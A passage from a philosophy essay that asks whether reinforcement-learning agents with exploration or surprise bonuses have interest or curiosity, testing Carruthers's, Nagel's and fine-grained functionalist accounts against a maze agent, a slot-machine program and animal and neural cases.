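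The motoric theory fits a learning-progress bonus best, because on that theory a reduction in ignorance rewards the animal, whereas a surprise bonus rewards the agent for the error itself. The bonus also arrives after the observation, while Carruthers's signal comes before it and starts the investigation. An agent can make up for this with value estimates or, like Haber and colleagues' agent, with a network that predicts the world model's errors.

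Two parts of the functional role are still missing. Carruthers's signal responds only to ignorance about something relevant, while standard bonuses don't depend on relevance. People's urges can also conflict with their decisions, as when a driver tries not to look at a car accident and finds the effort unpleasant. A standard agent has one policy and no separate urge to restrain. Requiring this conflict would exclude the agent, but it might also exclude bees, and the theory's main advantage was that it could include them.

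The slot-machine program also does fairly well on the motoric theory. Its bonus acts as a signal of ignorance, which the program weighs against the average payout. The program has no reward for learning, but adding one would take little work. A theory of content simple enough to apply to bees gives little reason to exclude such programs.

### Nagel on knowledge and surprise

Nagel defends the idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, in a form she thinks animals can satisfy. She defines knowledge as a mental state that, unlike belief, can only be of the truth. Creatures like us learn by correcting our prediction errors, so we gain knowledge when something surprises us. If surprise is also rewarding, a creature will seek out situations where it has something to learn. Correcting errors reduces surprise while the reward drives the creature to look for more, and together these processes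 speed up the growth of knowledge.

Nagel takes this from reinforcement learning, and she holds that its agents really gain knowledge. When training leads an agent to the best possible policy, its value estimates are stable because they are true. She considers these estimates mental because they also guide the agent's choices. An agent that finds surprise rewarding would then seem to have both parts of curiosity, the knowledge and the drive to gain more.

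By the same reasoning, the slot-machine program has mental states. If a machine pays out on 30% of tries, the program's average for that machine settles near 0.3 because that is the true rate, and the average guides the program's choices. Nagel could accept this, since choosing among slot machines is a standard problem in reinforcement learning. But it would disappoint anyone who adopted her account to get a more selective definition than the coarse one.

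Nagel's account also depends on how a creature measures surprise. She expects white noise to bore a curious agent, but an agent rewarded for surprise at each new image would keep watching it. She points out that such agents do better when they predict lasting features of their surroundings instead of raw sensations. She also expects reinforcement learning to teach an agent to give up small surprises, such as coin flips, for larger ones later. That can happen, but it doesn't with Viteri and colleagues' machine with an alarm, where an ideal surprise-seeker prefers the endless random display to finding out anything. An account based on information gain would better fit what Nagel says about knowledge.

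She criticizes Carruthers's earlier theory for claiming that prediction errors trigger curiosity. But Hsee and Ruan's participants were drawn to the uncertain pens before anything had violated their expectations. The motoric theory can explain this because "shock" and "no shock" are equally likely, so neither prediction wins and the ignorance signal takes over.

### Human types and Martian types

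We can also refine the definition by specifying the other mental states that interest affects. In *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, Nicholas Shea replies to Sprevak that the argument about Martians confuses two questions. The first is what makes something a psychological state at all, and the answer has to be broad enough to include Martians. The second is what makes something a belief, and for humans the answer can be detailed and mention links to consciousness or deliberate judgment. Martians can have their own psychological states, defined by how those states are linked to one another.

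Shea uses this to exclude notebooks. A person's notebook entries may lack the right links to her other states, and they have no links to any Martian's states.

In humans, interest is linked to many other states and behaviors. It competes with anxiety, often comes with enjoyment, and gives way to confusion when things stop making sense. People can decide to resist it or tell a friend about it. If these links define human interest, an agent with an exploration bonus doesn't have it. This conclusion isn't chauvinistic, because we can also say that a Martian lacks human interest without denying that she has a mind.

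The agent might still have its own counterpart of interest, depending on what the bonus can interact with. Its world model is somewhat like a set of beliefs, and the model and the bonus affect each other, as knowledge and interest do in people.

The task reward gives the agent something like other desires, since the agent can weigh an exploration bonus against the risk of a shock. A person who is both curious about a bear and afraid of it makes a similar trade-off. But her fear also changes what she notices and how she interprets it, while the risk of a shock only lowers the total reward the agent expects.

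Many agents lack other links altogether. They have no state that corresponds to deciding to put off their curiosity until the work is done, and nothing comparable to anxiety or enjoyment apart from the numbers already in the sum. The maze agent therefore has a small set of interrelated states, larger than the program's two numbers per machine and far smaller than a dog's. Shea's distinction doesn't by itself determine whether this set is large enough to be psychological. The dispute is then about what makes any state psychological, not just interest, and there may be no sharp minimum size.

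This approach also makes it harder to say that animals and humans share the same kind of interest. A dog watching a squirrel can't tell a friend about it and may never make a deliberate judgment. If interest is a human type, the dog has only dog interest. To say that the dog and its owner are both interested in the squirrel, we have to drop the links that only humans have. Someone can then ask why we don't drop enough links to include the agent. A reasonable answer is that a dog's interest can still affect its perception, fear, hunger, play and memory, so dropping a few links leaves most of the pattern in place, while including the agent would mean dropping most of it.

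### Matching the grain

A functionalist can also require particular brain processes, because these have causes and effects and so can be part of a functional definition. Such a definition is still functionalist, even though Hilary Putnam and others argued for functionalism in the 1960s partly because creatures with very different brains seemed able to share a mental state such as pain.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that Putnam's reasoning depends on describing minds and brains at different levels of detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, they think philosophers describe mental states coarsely enough that octopuses and humans both have pain, but brains finely enough that theirs differ. With the same level of detail for both, mental states and brain states match much more closely. Bechtel and Mundale also point out that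 neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision by studying monkeys, which would be difficult if vision worked differently in each species.

The table applies their point to interest, using the dopamine proposal for the finer description of the brain.

| Level of detail | Mental state | Mechanism | Do people and agents match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Being drawn to new things until they are familiar | A signal that falls with familiarity and influences choice | Yes, on both |
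| Fine | Being drawn to relevant things, and remembering them better | Dopamine acting on reward regions and the hippocampus | No, on both |

Someone who says the agent has the same interest as a person, only in different hardware, is probably combining the coarse description of the state with the fine description of the mechanism. Bechtel and Mundale's argument is a good warning against this, but we can't use it to choose a row.

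Weiskopf replies in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that a mismatch can be justified. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have lateral inhibition in their eyes: strongly stimulated cells dampen their neighbors' signals, which sharpens edges. According to the standard explanation, it also produces Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes beside a gradual change in brightness. The crab does this with a tangle of nerve fibers and the chemical histamine, while mammals use orderly layers of other kinds of cells and a different chemical. Engineers have built silicon retinas that do it with circuits. A scientist can explain the sharpening of edges in the same way in all three cases.

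Weiskopf's other examples include a circuit of three neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a lobster's digestive system. In computer simulations, more than 450,000 versions of the circuit produced suitable rhythms. Researchers also replaced one of the living neurons with an electronic one and could get the circuit to produce the same overall pattern.

These examples are counterexamples to the claim that a shared function always requires similar hardware. They give less support to the claim that the maze agent is interested. Lateral inhibition is only one part of vision, and a crab, a person and a silicon chip can share it without seeing in the same way. Similarly, people and agents could share a reward for learning, which could help explain why both approach things and later leave them, even if interest as a whole occurs only in people and some animals.

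Scientists can also discover a difference in function by finding a difference in mechanism. Mark Couch, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives the example of octopus and primate eyes. The two have different pigments and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, even though they look like two ways of doing the same thing. Similarly, dopamine may affect both choice and memory, while the bonus affects only choice, and as a result the two systems differ in what they retain.

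### How much biology a role requires

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the functions themselves limit what can perform them. In a well-known thought experiment, someone replaces the cells of a brain one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and the person carries on as before. Cao objects that a neuron does much more than send electrical pulses. It responds to gases such as nitric oxide that diffuse through the surrounding tissue, interacts with neighboring cells called astrocytes, and changes in ways that affect its later responses. Timing matters too, and simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A replacement that did all these jobs fast enough might have to be very like a living cell.

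In the brain, a single chemical often does several things. Cells use ATP both for energy and as a signal. Cao cites research on dopamine's role in blood flow and cognitive control as well as in reward. The bonus, by contrast, is a number added to a sum. If the role of interest includes most of what dopamine does, no current agent comes close to filling it.

Cao acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism "pushes us towards a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mental". The best defense is that such a theory excludes machines because of what their parts fail to do, not because of what they are made of. The color of the brain is irrelevant because it has no function, and a creature made of unfamiliar materials would qualify if its parts did the same jobs as the brain's. Whether any other materials could do those jobs is a question for chemistry and physics.

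A neural definition of interest also doesn't have to cover other species. Lewis pointed out in 1969 that there can be only one winning lottery number even though it was 61 last week and is 03 this week, because we mean one number per week. In the same way, interest could be one kind of brain state in humans and another in octopuses. This avoids chauvinism toward octopuses, but the same reasoning allows interest to be a third kind of state in machines.

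Even species that look very different can share detailed biological mechanisms. John Bickle, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, points to a chain of chemical signals that turns short-term memories into lasting ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. When experimenters altered one protein in the chain, the animals kept their short-term memory but couldn't form lasting memories. A definition of memory at this level of detail would include a fly and exclude every computer. That might be a sensible way to classify memory mechanisms, but it is no reason to think the fly is more interested in anything than the maze agent is.

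Cao's doubts are mainly about the full set of mental states people have in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about machines that reproduce a very specific ability under restricted conditions, because far fewer details of the brain matter to such an ability. Choosing among four families of monsters is one such ability. Staying with a proof, forgetting the noise in the corridor and explaining the result to a friend a week later involves much more of the brain.

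But even then, a neural detail belongs in the definition of interest only if it helps explain one of interest's effects. Dopamine in the hippocampus qualifies because it may explain why people remember interesting answers. We can describe it without chemistry, as a signal that makes investigating attractive and strengthens the memory of what the investigation finds, and an engineer could try to build such a signal. Other details could be built only by making living cells. They may be essential to keeping a brain alive, but a functionalist who requires them for interest still has to show what they contribute to it.
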